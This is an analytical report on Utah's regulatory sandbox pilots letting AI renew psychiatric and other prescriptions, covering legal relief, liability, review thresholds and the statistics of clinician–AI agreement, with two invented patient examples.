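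Other medicines can make a long-standing prescription dangerous. SSRIs and SNRIs raise the risk of bleeding when a patient also takes ibuprofen, aspirin or a blood thinner. They can also cause serotonin syndrome, an occasionally fatal reaction with agitation, fever and stiff muscles, when combined with the painkiller tramadol or the herbal remedy St. John's wort. The chatbot would have to ask about every new medicine, including supplements and over-the-counter drugs, to catch these combinations.

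The published triggers list the main psychiatric dangers, but they cover most of the physical ones only as "severe adverse effects", when the harm may already have begun. Legion may ask more than the summaries report, and its exact questions are among the most useful things it could publish before opening.

### Two invented patients

The two patients below are invented, and the details show how the published rules would apply to them.

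Ruth is 44 and lives in Ogden. She has treated her panic disorder with 100 milligrams of sertraline a day for three years, and she last saw her doctor three months ago. Her refills have run out, and the next available appointment is five weeks away. She agrees to use the AI, verifies her identity and uploads a photo of her pill bottle. She reports that her panic attacks are rare, that she has no side effects and that she takes no other medicines. She is not pregnant and has had no thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

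One example is a patient whose last appointment was three months ago. Her drug is on the list, her dose has not changed, and she has never been in a psychiatric hospital, so the AI can renew her prescription. A clinician would have to approve the renewal first if her request were among the first 250. She will need another visit within three months if the six-month limit runs from her last appointment, or within six months if it runs from her first AI renewal.

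Dale is 52 and lives in St. George. He has taken 150 milligrams of venlafaxine XR a day for depression for four years. His drug, dose and history meet the same rules as Ruth's. When the chatbot asks how the drug is working, he says he has never felt better. When it asks about sleep, he says he has slept four hours a night for two weeks without feeling tired. He has also put most of his savings into a new business.

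These are possible signs of mania, so the AI must send the request to a clinician. If the chatbot had asked only whether his symptoms had worsened, he would have said no, and his request would have looked as safe as Ruth's.

On Friday afternoon, Dale has one capsule left. Suddenly stopping venlafaxine often causes dizziness, nausea and sensations like electric shocks, but continuing it could make the mania worse. A clinician should decide between these risks, but the request may not reach the queue until Monday or even Wednesday. Under Utah's emergency rule, a pharmacist could give him another 30 days' supply over the weekend, but would not know about the warning signs unless Dale or Legion mentioned them.

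## How Utah set aside its licensing rules and who answers for harm

Utah law lets only licensed people order prescription drugs from a pharmacy, and software cannot hold a license. If Legion's AI sent renewals on its own without the agreement, the state could treat this as unlicensed practice of medicine, even if the decisions were good. The law firm Dinsmore identifies this as the main legal concern about Doctronic's pilot, because the system makes clinical judgments and prescribes. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, an analysis by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, calls that pilot a significant departure from how states traditionally control medical practice.

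Utah made its exception under SB 149, the 2024 law that created the Office of AI Policy. The law also set up the Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory, a program officials often call the sandbox. Under Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), the laboratory exists to study the risks and benefits of AI, encourage responsible use and work out which rules the state should change.

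Doctronic's contract cites sections 13-72-301 and 13-72-302 of the code as the office's authority to sign it. In 2026, the Utah Legislature's *H.B. 320* amended the law, and the power to make agreements is now in section 13-72-401. The amendment also introduced "joint interpretation agreements", which clarify how a rule applies to an AI product.

To qualify for an agreement, a company must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test and a plan to limit the risks, and that the test is small enough for those risks. It must also show that its technology has potential benefits for consumers that "may outweigh" the risks. This bar is low enough that the office can sign an agreement before anyone has shown that the product is safe. That makes sense for a program meant to gather evidence, but it means that an agreement is weak evidence of safety.

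In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Utah's Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said they consult practicing specialists before signing any health agreement. They also noted that the state's Medical Licensing Board, which had asked them to suspend Doctronic's pilot, has only an advisory role.

### What the licensing agency agreed not to enforce

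The most detailed public account of the legal relief is Doctronic's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although titled a draft, it has signatures from October 2025. The attached Schedule A lists the rules that the Division of Professional Licensing will not enforce.

Schedule A lets Doctronic's AI issue renewal authorizations to pharmacists licensed in Utah. The division promises not to act against the company for "unlawful conduct" over these renewals. Under Utah Code's *Division of Professional Licensing Act*, that term includes practicing a licensed profession without a license. The promise covers only renewals that follow the contract, so the division could still pursue the company if the AI renewed a drug outside the formulary.

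Utah's telehealth law created another problem. It requires providers to document a patient's relevant history and current symptoms, and it generally forbids them from prescribing to someone they have no relationship with based only on an online questionnaire or the patient's own account. A chatbot interview can closely resemble either of these.

The contract handles this by treating the AI as compliant if it follows the steps in Doctronic's proposal. These include checking the prescription against Surescripts, a network that collects pharmacies' dispensing records, and asking about side effects, allergies and other drugs. The AI meets the duty to refer patients elsewhere when they need it by following the company's escalation rules. Much of the patient's protection therefore depends on how well the company designed its process.

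The contract drops some telehealth duties entirely. The AI does not need a license in good standing, which an AI cannot hold, nor does it have to create a medical record and make it available to the patient. If a renewal went wrong, the patient's next doctor and a lawyer would both want to know what the patient had told the chatbot. Doctronic promised to log every decision, and federal privacy law may give patients access to what the company holds, but Schedule A does not guarantee that access.

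Schedule A also protects the physician whose name appears on the renewal. Doctors would normally risk discipline for putting their name on orders without assessing the patients, but the division agrees not to act against a clinician who relies on the AI, serves only as the named prescriber, and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider.

This protection probably does not cover a clinician who carelessly approves a request, because that clinician has done more than supply a name. If so, the threat of discipline would weaken as the AI goes from having humans check every renewal to working without them.

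The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its public answers that the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched", which is true only in the sense that the standards still exist. Under Doctronic's contract, the agency in charge of them will not enforce them against a physician who was merely the named prescriber.

### Which of these terms apply to Legion

The state's public register, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Authorized AI Pilots*, describes Legion's relief in similar terms. If the AI renews a prescription in place of a licensed prescriber, the division will not take action over unlicensed or unprofessional conduct or breaches of the telehealth rules. The register's entry for Doctronic describes that company's relief as "the same". Legion is therefore very likely protected from action over unlicensed practice and telehealth,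 though its telehealth exceptions may differ in detail.

It is less clear whether Legion's named physicians have the same protection as Doctronic's. The register lists protection for physicians in Nolla Health's acne pilot but not in Legion's. But Legion's entry does include the term "unprofessional conduct", which in Utah's licensing law generally means misconduct by someone who holds or seeks a license. This suggests that the company's clinicians get some protection too.

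The two companies also made somewhat different promises, according to the register's summaries of their contracts. Only Legion's entry lists malpractice insurance that covers AI-related liability, and only Doctronic's lists a ban on selling user data and a requirement for outside testers to try to make the system fail. Either contract may contain more than its summary shows.

### Who a patient could sue

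The relief protects a company from the licensing agency but not from legal claims by its patients. Under the statute, a participant must still obey every law that its agreement does not expressly change. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's fact sheet on Legion says the agreement does not waive any liability or legal remedies for patients who are harmed.

If the AI missed the signs of mania in a patient like Dale and renewed his venlafaxine, and he ended up in the hospital, he could sue Legion. He could probably also sue the physician named on the order, whom the office regards as the prescriber of record. He could not sue the software, because it is not a legal person.

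Suing the state would be difficult because, under the statute, the state is not responsible for losses arising from a company's participation. Doctronic's contract also requires the company to protect the office and the division from claims over its work. Legion's may have a similar clause.

Dale would still have to prove his claim, which in an ordinary malpractice case means showing that the care fell below an accepted standard and that this caused the harm. Experts usually compare what the defendant did with what a reasonably careful clinician would have done. A court would have to decide how that comparison works for an AI, and what to expect of a physician who never saw the request. Legion might argue that a human reviewer would have missed the same signs, or that Dale's mania would have put him in the hospital even if he had stopped the drug that day.

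A company can also try to limit its liability through the terms that patients accept when they sign up, as Doctronic did. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that Doctronic had stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that using its services did not create a doctor–patient relationship. The terms also capped damages for each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, the cap would have been $200 for almost every patient.

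The office had already signed a contract that preserved patients' legal remedies. It now proposed removing the malpractice clause, dropping the denial of a doctor–patient relationship for AI renewals, and lifting the cap for claims about those renewals. A court might have refused to enforce the existing terms anyway, but they could have discouraged patients from suing.

Legion signed its agreement about seven weeks before the office published these findings. In its current answers, the office says that participating companies may not "broadly" disclaim liability for medical harm, and this appears to apply to Legion. The register lists a similar ban for Nolla Health and Expect Fitness but not for Legion. Patients should therefore read Legion's terms before they opt in, especially any limit on damages.

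Insurance matters because a startup may not have enough money to pay for a serious injury. According to the office's answers, before enrolling any patients each company must either carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI or self-insure, which means paying claims from its own funds. According to the register, Legion agreed to carry insurance, which protects patients better if the company fails. The published summaries do not give the amount of cover, but the office sees the policy before it signs, since Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* lists the insurance policy and customer agreement among the documents an applicant must provide.

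Privacy law also stays in force. Doctronic's contract adds stricter terms, including a ban on using patient data for advertising, even with names removed. For Legion, the office confirms only that the usual privacy laws apply and that the company's reports to the state are not meant to contain identifiable patient records.

Other state agencies can still act. According to the register, a sandbox agreement is no defense if a company breaks consumer protection law, for example by misleading customers. A company that told patients Utah had certified its AI as safe could face action for misleading them, because under the statute, signing an agreement is not an endorsement or approval by the state.

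Doctronic's contract forbids the company from mentioning the agreement in advertising without the office's written permission. Legion has promoted its Utah authorization heavily in job ads and its launch post, but the state's summary of Legion's terms does not mention a similar restriction, and Legion may have had permission.

### When Legion's 12 months begin

Doctronic's contract runs for 12 months from signing, which was on 24 October 2025 according to the register. It allows one extension of up to 12 months, which the company must request at least 30 days before the contract ends. The statute now allows two extensions, though the office can refuse either. In mid-October 2026 the register still listed the pilot as active until 24 October and listed no extension.

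According to the register, Legion signed on 19 March 2026 but "the demonstration period has not started yet". That entry does not support an end date of March 2027, which would apply if Legion had the same clause and would come soon after a launch in late December. The register has the same note for August AI and Expect Fitness, which signed in October. Nolla Health signed on 22 September and began its term on 5 October, so the office does not always start a term at signature.

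If Legion's period starts when the service launches in late December, the company will have until late December 2027, much longer than the about eleven weeks it would have under Doctronic's clause. With both extensions, the pilot could last until the end of 2029. The register does not specify what starts the period, so the exact end date is unknown.

The statute defines the demonstration period as the time when the regulatory relief is in effect, so Legion presumably has no permission to let its AI authorize renewals until that period starts. This fits Constantin's report that the launch had not yet happened.

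The office may end an agreement early for any reason, and the ordinary rules then apply again. Doctronic's contract also lets the company withdraw for any reason. Either way, patients who had relied on the AI would need to find a human prescriber, perhaps with only a few pills left. According to the register, Intermountain Health, a Utah hospital system with a separate agreement, must keep up its patient safety duties if funding for a pilot ends. Legion's entry does not list such a duty.

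### What federal law still requires

Utah can set aside only its own rules. The office says its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority over medical products, software and devices, and that it coordinates with federal agencies. The FDA can still act, and this coordination does not mean it has approved anything. As of early December 2026, the public record on Legion's pilot contains neither an FDA clearance nor an FDA statement that the system does not need one.

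The FDA can regulate software as a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose or treat disease. Congress has exempted some programs that advise health professionals, as long as the professional can independently review the reasons for a recommendation. In Legion's first stage, the system partly resembles these programs because a clinician checks every request, but patients also use it directly. The exemption is a much weaker fit once the AI can send a renewal to the pharmacy without a clinician's approval. The FDA could then ask for evidence of safety or decide not to intervene, as it does with some software it considers low-risk.

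Federal drug law separately requires that a pharmacy dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law" to prescribe it, or as a refill that the prescriber has authorized. The physician's name on each renewal therefore matters for compliance with federal law as well as for lawsuits. Utah holds that the physician still issues the order, which the AI sends under a protocol. It is unsettled whether this satisfies federal law when the physician never looks at the individual request.

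The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in Congress in January 2025, would remove that doubt. It would allow AI to qualify as a prescriber if a state authorized it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. Utah's pilot does not require FDA review. The bill would be unnecessary if current law plainly allowed AI to prescribe.

### How other states treat medical AI

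States have been passing laws on medical AI quickly, but mostly to restrict it or make companies disclose its use. In the first half of 2026, state legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care, and 29 became law across 20 states, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). Seven states set new requirements for consumer chatbots, many of which address mental health.

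Illinois and Nevada have gone furthest in restricting AI in mental health care. Both passed laws in 2025 that restrict companies from offering AI to the public as a therapy provider but let professionals use it for administrative work. Legislators had therapy chatbots in mind, so it is unclear how either law would apply to a same-dose renewal of an antidepressant. Legion would need to resolve that question and meet the ordinary rules on who may prescribe before it offered the service in either state.

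California's AB 489 prohibits AI systems from claiming or implying that they are licensed health care providers, and the state's professional licensing boards enforce it (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). Legion calls its long-term goal "the AI doctor", a name it might not be able to use with patients in California.

Mississippi's *House Bill 1717*, as introduced in 2026, would require a licensed clinician to review and approve any AI output that materially contributes to a diagnosis, treatment plan or order. Only the first 250 renewals in Legion's pilot, which a clinician approves in advance, could meet that standard.

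Utah also restricts mental health AI. Its 2025 law requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI before a conversation begins and whenever a user asks, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker*. The law bans the sale of individual users' data, with some exceptions for clinical use. Utah sets general limits and then grants individual companies narrow exceptions.

BABL AI's *Utah Launches First State-Backed Pilot Allowing Autonomous AI to Renew Prescriptions* reported that Arizona, Texas and Wyoming were exploring paths similar to Utah's. BABL AI, which sells AI audits, gave few details, and a state can support AI testing in general without letting software renew prescriptions. Texas would matter most to Legion because its clinic is there.

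A pilot confined to Utah can still affect pharmacies elsewhere. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* says the policy raises questions for pharmacies and providers that work across state lines. For example, a mail-order pharmacy might hold a Utah license but fill the prescription in a state whose law does not recognize an AI renewal. Doctronic's contract covers renewals sent to pharmacists with a Utah license, but Utah cannot change the rules those pharmacists must follow in other states.

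### Options for permanent rules

The agreement can last three years at most, so the legislature or the licensing agency will have to change the ordinary rules if AI renewals are to continue in Utah after that. In slides for the Medical Licensing Board, the state presented four possible models, which it called "hypotheses", and asked the board to help evaluate them.

The most cautious option is collaborative practice, in which the AI works under a physician's oversight. Many states already use such arrangements for nurse practitioners and pharmacists. A physician might set the rules for renewals, take difficult cases and remain responsible for the results. This would be close to what Legion has now. The main issue would be how much the physician must do, because a doctor who could supervise tens of thousands of renewals without looking at any of them would provide little real oversight.

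A more radical option is to license the AI itself, much as the state licenses physicians. The FDA would evaluate the system's training, Utah would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the Division of Professional Licensing would then enforce professional standards against it. The comparison with a medical residency is limited because a doctor retains most of what they learn from seeing many kinds of patients over several years, whereas a company can replace the model behind its service overnight. The new version may make different mistakes. The plan also depends on the FDA's cooperation, which Utah cannot require.

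The slides also propose a clinical-trial framework, which would base permission on evidence from structured, monitored trials. Researchers could assign some patients to AI renewals and others to ordinary care, then compare missed doses, relapses and hospital stays. A trial would be slower and more expensive than a pilot, and a small one might miss serious harms if they are rare. But it would give the best evidence on whether patients do better or worse with the AI.

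Under lifecycle management, the state would instead focus on monitoring AI systems after approval for harm to patients, bias against particular groups and "model drift", when a system's performance changes over time. This monitoring seems necessary under any of the other regulatory models, since a good result in 2027 would be weak evidence about a system that the company has since rebuilt. Lifecycle management alone would not set a standard for how good an AI must be before it treats its first patient.

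Other states may soon consider similar ideas. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for mostly conservative state legislators, has published the *Clinical AI Services Act* to cover AI that performs clinical work. The act would create an Advisory Board of Autonomous Clinical Practice within a state's licensing agency. Its definition of a clinical AI service excludes software that only advises a licensed professional who keeps the authority to decide. The exclusion would not cover Legion's AI once it could send renewals without approval.

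The Office of AI Policy must report its findings and recommended legislation to a legislative committee before 30 November each year. Legion had no patients to report on by that date in 2026, and it will have few by the time the legislature meets in January 2027. If Utah writes permanent rules for AI renewals that soon, it will have to rely mainly on Doctronic's results.

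## What the planned reviews can and cannot show

The case for letting Legion's AI work alone will rest mainly on clinicians checking its first 1,250 requests. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes three stages:

1. For the first 250 requests, a clinician reviews each case before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. Concordance, the share of cases in which the clinician agrees with the AI, must be more than 98%.
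2. For the next 1,000 requests, the AI can send renewals straight to the pharmacy, and a clinician reviews every case afterwards. Concordance must be more than 99%.
3. From then on, clinicians check a random sample each month. Hart puts it at around 5 to 10% of requests, and TechRepublic says that incidents will also trigger audits.

Doctronic's contract has the same three stages but sets no numerical pass mark. Its stages are also measured in patients, while Legion's are measured in requests, so Legion's first stage of 250 requests may cover far fewer than 250 people. Someone who takes both sertraline and trazodone could account for two requests, and for two more when the next supply runs out.

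Legion's monthly reports must cover accepted and denied renewals, concordance, complaints and harm to patients. Doctronic's contract requires more detailed reports, with separate agreement rates for acceptances and denials, descriptions of trends its physicians have noticed, and excerpts from a random sample of cases. Doctronic must also give the state a final report on harm, complaints and lawsuits within 30 days of the contract's end. Legion may have similar duties, but the published summaries do not list them.

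### Who does the reviewing

Official descriptions differ on whether the reviewer must be a physician. The wording is "licensed physician" in the office's fact sheet, "licensed clinician" on the Utah Department of Commerce's page about the pilot, and "Utah-licensed clinician" in TechRepublic's report, which drew on the full agreement. The agreement is what binds Legion, so the broader wording is probably right, which would allow a nurse practitioner to do the job. That need not make the review weaker, since a psychiatric nurse practitioner may know these drugs better than a physician from another specialty.

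Who pays the reviewers matters more, because Legion needs them to agree with its AI before it can stop paying for a check on every request. The published accounts of Legion's agreement leave out who pays them, but the reviewers will probably work for Legion. Doctronic's contract refers to that company's "in-house licensed physicians", and Legion already employs or contracts with psychiatric clinicians.

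This can affect the result even when reviewers are honest, because some renewals are close calls, such as a patient who reports sleeping badly but otherwise feels well. The AI passes with four disagreements in 250 renewals but fails with five, so one close call could decide whether it moves on to the next stage.

TechRepublic mentions an analysis of the Doctronic pilot in *JAMA Health Forum*, a health policy journal, that called for independent evaluation and public reporting of performance. In October, Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that Utah had since moved in that direction. Neither of the state's summaries of the Legion pilot mentions an outside evaluator.

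### If Legion misses a threshold

Legion must score above 98% before it can move on, so a lower score should mean that clinicians keep checking every renewal in advance. The published accounts do not explain how Legion could try again. It might review another 250 requests, add new cases to the old total, or change the system and start over.

Doctronic's contract has a general procedure for unmet obligations. The office can ask for fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the company can't produce an adequate plan, the agreement ends and the licensing agency can enforce the ordinary rules again. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing also told the state's medical board that the office could modify or cancel Doctronic's pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. Utah can end Legion's agreement too, but the power to cancel doesn't specify when the pilot must stop.

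Such a rule would be most useful during the 1,000 requests that clinicians review afterwards. Once they have disagreed with the AI ten times, Legion can no longer pass. The public summaries do not require Legion to go back to checking every renewal in advance at that point, though that would be the obvious response. They also give no deadline for the reviews. A clinician who finds a mistake the same day may be able to stop the pharmacy from filling the prescription, but two weeks later the patient may already be taking the pills.

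### What the numbers can rule out

Agreement above 98% across 250 cases allows at most four disagreements, because five would make it exactly 98%. Agreement above 99% across 1,000 cases allows at most nine.

A score on 250 requests only estimates how often clinicians would disagree with the AI over many thousands, and chance can make the estimate higher or lower than the long-run rate. Four disagreements in 250, a bare pass, is a rate of 1.6%. If the long-run rate were 4%, the average batch of 250 would contain ten disagreements, but slightly under 3% of batches would contain four or fewer. By the usual 95% standard, a bare pass is therefore compatible with a long-run rate of up to about 4%, twice what the threshold seems to allow. Nine disagreements in 1,000 would be compatible with a rate of up to about 1.7%.

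The table shows how often systems with different long-run rates would pass each stage. It treats every request as independent, which makes the reviews look more informative than they are if the same patients come back several times.

| Long-run disagreement rate | Chance of passing the 250 | Chance of passing the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | Under 1% |
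| 3% | 13% | Almost none |

The check on the first 250 requests is fairly weak. A system with a 3% disagreement rate would pass about one time in eight, and if Legion could make three separate attempts without improving the system, it would have about a 34% chance of passing at least once. The check on the next 1,000 is much stricter, and such a system would almost certainly fail it, but by then the AI would be sending out renewals without approval. At a 3% rate, the tenth disagreement would come after about 333 requests on average, and the full 1,000 would contain about 30 disagreements.

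These figures are for all the drugs together. If 250 requests were spread evenly over some 15 drugs, each drug would have about 17. Even if the reviewer agreed with the AI on all 17 for one drug, the long-run disagreement rate for that drug could still be as high as 16%. In practice, many of the requests will probably be for common drugs such as sertraline, leaving only a handful for some of the others.

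Serious harm is harder to measure because it should be rare. Even if none of the 1,250 cases led to serious harm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.24% per request. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no serious harm in 1,250 cases is (1 − *p*)^1250, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.24%. After *n* cases with no serious harm, the rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/*n*.

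A rate of 0.24% would mean 24 serious harms in every 10,000 renewals. Some known dangers are rarer, such as seizures from slow-release bupropion, which affect about 1 in 1,000 patients at doses up to 300 milligrams a day, according to the drug's label. The pilot could easily finish its first 1,250 requests without a seizure even if the AI never asked about alcohol or eating disorders.

The monthly samples would also miss most rare mistakes at first. If the AI handled 1,000 renewals a month and made a dangerous error in two of them, a 5% sample would include at least one of the two in about one month out of ten, and a 10% sample in about one month out of five. Over a year with 24 such errors, the chance of sampling at least one would be about 71% with 5% samples and 92% with 10% samples, though the reviewer would still have to recognize the error.

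### What agreement leaves out

Concordance counts all disagreements equally. An AI decision to escalate a patient the reviewer would have approved makes the patient wait, but it counts the same as approving a patient who is becoming manic, whose illness the drug may make worse. Doctronic's reviewers also score each disagreement for medical risk. Adding such scores to Legion's reports would be sensible if the agreement doesn't already require them.

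The score also depends on how many of the reviewed cases are difficult. Suppose 246 of the first 250 patients are fine and four have signs of mania. An AI that approved everybody would disagree with a careful reviewer only four times, so it would score 98.4% and pass despite missing every patient it was supposed to stop. Separate figures for acceptances and denials would at least show that it had denied nobody. The most useful figure would be the share of unsafe requests that the AI caught, which in this example is zero out of four.

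High agreement can also mean that the AI and the reviewer made the same mistake. If neither checks a 61-year-old's citalopram dose against the lower maximum for people over 60, the case counts as a success. The risk is greater if the reviewer reads only the chatbot's questions and the patient's answers, because the answers won't cover anything the chatbot didn't ask about.

Some facts may be hidden from both, such as a dose change by another doctor or a recent pregnancy that the patient doesn't mention. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives the pregnancy example in its memo on Doctronic. Brent Kious, the University of Utah psychiatrist, told Hart that patients may answer inaccurately or fail to recognize a side effect.

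#### When the reviewer sees the AI's answer first

People who check a computer's work tend to accept its suggestions even when the evidence points the other way, which is known as automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested this by asking 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from about 80% to 20%.

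Reading an X-ray is a different task from renewing sertraline, so these percentages don't carry over to Legion. But Legion's reviewers may be more exposed to the problem in one respect. Nearly every case they see should be a routine approval, and after a long run of correct answers it takes some effort to check the next one for mistakes.

If reviewers defer even moderately to the AI, a poor system could pass. Suppose the AI wrongly approves 12 of the first 250 requests and the reviewer catches four of those mistakes. Legion would report 98.4% agreement and pass, although the AI had erred in 4.8% of cases.

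Clinicians also disagree with each other, so it is unrealistic to expect a perfect reviewer. In field trials for the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, pairs of clinicians separately interviewed the same patients. Their agreement on major depression was only 0.28, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Deciding whether to continue an existing drug should usually be easier than diagnosing a patient, so agreement on renewals is probably much higher.

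No one has published how often two clinicians would agree on the requests that Legion's AI will handle, which makes 99% agreement between reviewers and the AI hard to interpret. If two clinicians working separately would agree only 95% of the time, 99% agreement with the AI would suggest that reviewers were deferring to it. If they would agree 99.9% of the time, 99% agreement would mean that the AI was noticeably worse than a second clinician.

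#### Harm that comes later

Reviewers judge each decision around the time it is made, so the concordance rate will not show whether the patient becomes manic six weeks later or stays for years on a drug they no longer need. Legion must report adverse outcomes, but it can report only those it learns about. Doctronic's contract covers only those "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who cancels the subscription and later goes to a hospital may never tell Legion.

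A wrong denial can also do harm, because a patient who can't get an appointment may run out of venlafaxine and stop taking it abruptly. The reviewer might still agree that the AI was right to be cautious, and the case would then count toward the pass mark regardless of what happened to the patient.

### A more informative test

Utah could learn more from the first 250 requests without asking Legion for more patients. Reviewers could decide each request before seeing the AI's decision, which would remove most of the automation bias. A second clinician could review at least some of the requests in the same way, to show how often two humans agree. An outside specialist could then settle the disagreements and rate how dangerous each mistake would have been.

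Blinded review would not reveal facts that the patient left out. To find those omissions, reviewers would need to compare what patients told the chatbot with medical records from those willing to share them, and count how often the two conflict. The office has recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or see one of its clinicians by video. It also wants the company to note why patients decline.

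Before launch, Legion could test how the AI handles rare dangers by having it process 300 invented cases, written by clinicians, with signs of mania, risky drug combinations or hints of suicidal thoughts. If the AI escalated all 300, its miss rate on similar cases would be below about 1%, by the rule of three. Real patients may describe their symptoms less clearly, but 250 real requests might include only one or two people with mania.

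To find out what happens to patients, someone would have to contact them after three and six months, including those who had left the service. Pharmacy and hospital data could show whether they missed doses, changed drugs or needed urgent care. These results would mean little without a comparison group, because people who choose an AI renewal may be younger, healthier or more comfortable with technology than other patients. The office acknowledged this self-selection problem in its memo on Doctronic.

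Legion already has a waitlist, which it could use to create a fair comparison group. If more people want the service than it can take at first, a lottery could decide who starts now and who waits three months with their usual care. If 20% of patients on usual care ran out of their medication and AI renewals cut that to 15%, researchers would need about 900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For the same chance of detecting a doubling of serious harm from 0.5% to 1%, they would need about 4,700 in each. The pilot could therefore test whether AI renewals help people stay supplied with medication long before it had enough patients to tell whether they are as safe as a clinician's.

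The state would also need to publish the results in enough detail for others to check them. For each drug, it would need to report how many requests the AI approved, denied and escalated, what the reviewer decided in each group, and how serious the disagreements were. It should also identify which version of the AI made the decisions.

Doctronic's pilot gives some idea of what to expect. The state has released figures showing that reviewers mostly agreed with the AI, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. But by about three months after the service went live, the state and the company had agreed to collect core safety data first and leave most measures of benefit until later, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. The office said then that it did not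 yet have robust evidence of benefits. If Utah takes the same approach with Legion, the first reports may show how often a clinician agreed with the AI but not whether patients were better off.

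## Results and disputes from Utah's earlier Doctronic pilot

Utah announced Doctronic's pilot of AI prescription renewals on 6 January 2026, around the time the first renewals went out. Doctronic's AI can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. Most treat physical conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes, but some are SSRIs.

Patients start on a website or by scanning a code at a pharmacy counter. The system confirms their identity and that they are in Utah, and a chatbot asks about symptoms, side effects, recent health changes, other medicines and whether they have been taking the drug as prescribed. According to Doctronic's *Prescription refills* page, the service also checks the patient's pharmacy records through Surescripts, and allergies and drug interactions in a commercial database. If anything looks wrong, a physician from Doctronic's telehealth service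 takes over.

| | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement signed | 24 October 2025 | 19 March 2026 |
| First renewals | Around the turn of the year | None known by 5 December 2026 |
| Drugs | About 190, mostly for physical conditions | About 15, all psychiatric |
| Price | $4 per renewal | $19 a month, as of April |
| Proof of prescription | Pharmacy records | For instance, a photo of the pill bottle |
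| Cases a clinician checks in advance | First 250 patients (company's account: first 250 renewals per drug class) | First 250 requests |
| Required agreement with clinicians | No figure in the contract | Above 98%, then above 99% |

Accounts differ on how many cases physicians must check before Doctronic's AI can work alone. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fortune (2026) that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category. The contract bases the requirement on the number of patients instead. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, and Healthesystems, a company that manages drug benefits, also describe it that way. With ten categories, Oskowitz's version would require doctors to check 2,500 renewals. Under the contract, their review could end after 250 patients, only a few of whom might take an antidepressant.

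It is also unclear how many prescriptions will be reviewed in the next stage. State officials wrote in April that a clinician would have to review prescriptions soon after the AI issued them, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that Doctronic would check 10% of cases.

### The published results

Utah first gave results in a short update on its page about the pilot, written about three months after the service opened. The update was written by 28 April, when Cabrera (2026) quoted it in *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program*. At the time of the update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received two monthly reports, and neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of a serious safety incident. Doctronic had used a published scale to rate the medical risk of cases where its AI and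 a clinician disagreed, and it rated the reported cases "no risk", "minor risk" or "minor-to-moderate risk".

These ratings are mildly reassuring, but Doctronic made them itself, and they cover only the problems a reviewer noticed. The office did not give the number of cases in each category. The lack of serious incidents is also weak evidence of how an AI would perform alone, because a physician had to authorize every renewal.

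In May, a state data sheet gave fuller figures for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as needing new lab work. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, about the other 9%. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered the other 31% overly cautious.

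A second physician then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, and both wanted more information in the remaining 3% or so.

Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended 72 renewals. The first physician questioned six or seven of them, and both physicians questioned about two. The AI escalated the other 28, and the physicians considered about nine of those escalations unnecessary. The AI and the first physician agreed in about 85% of cases (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69).

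Legion has to score above 98% on its first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements between reviewers and the AI. At Doctronic's rate, there would be about 38. A much more generous count, ignoring unnecessary escalations and including only the renewals that both physicians queried, would still leave about five disagreements in 180 recommended renewals, or 97% agreement.

Legion's AI may do better, since the drugs it renews need fewer lab tests. But a score above 98% would be much higher than the only real-world figures available, and the state would need to find out whether the AI was better or the reviewers were less critical.

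Doctronic's own earlier figure was also much higher. In January the company told Fortune that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. The number probably comes from its study of 500 telehealth consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99% of cases (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). Choosing a treatment plan is a different task from deciding whether a renewal is safe.

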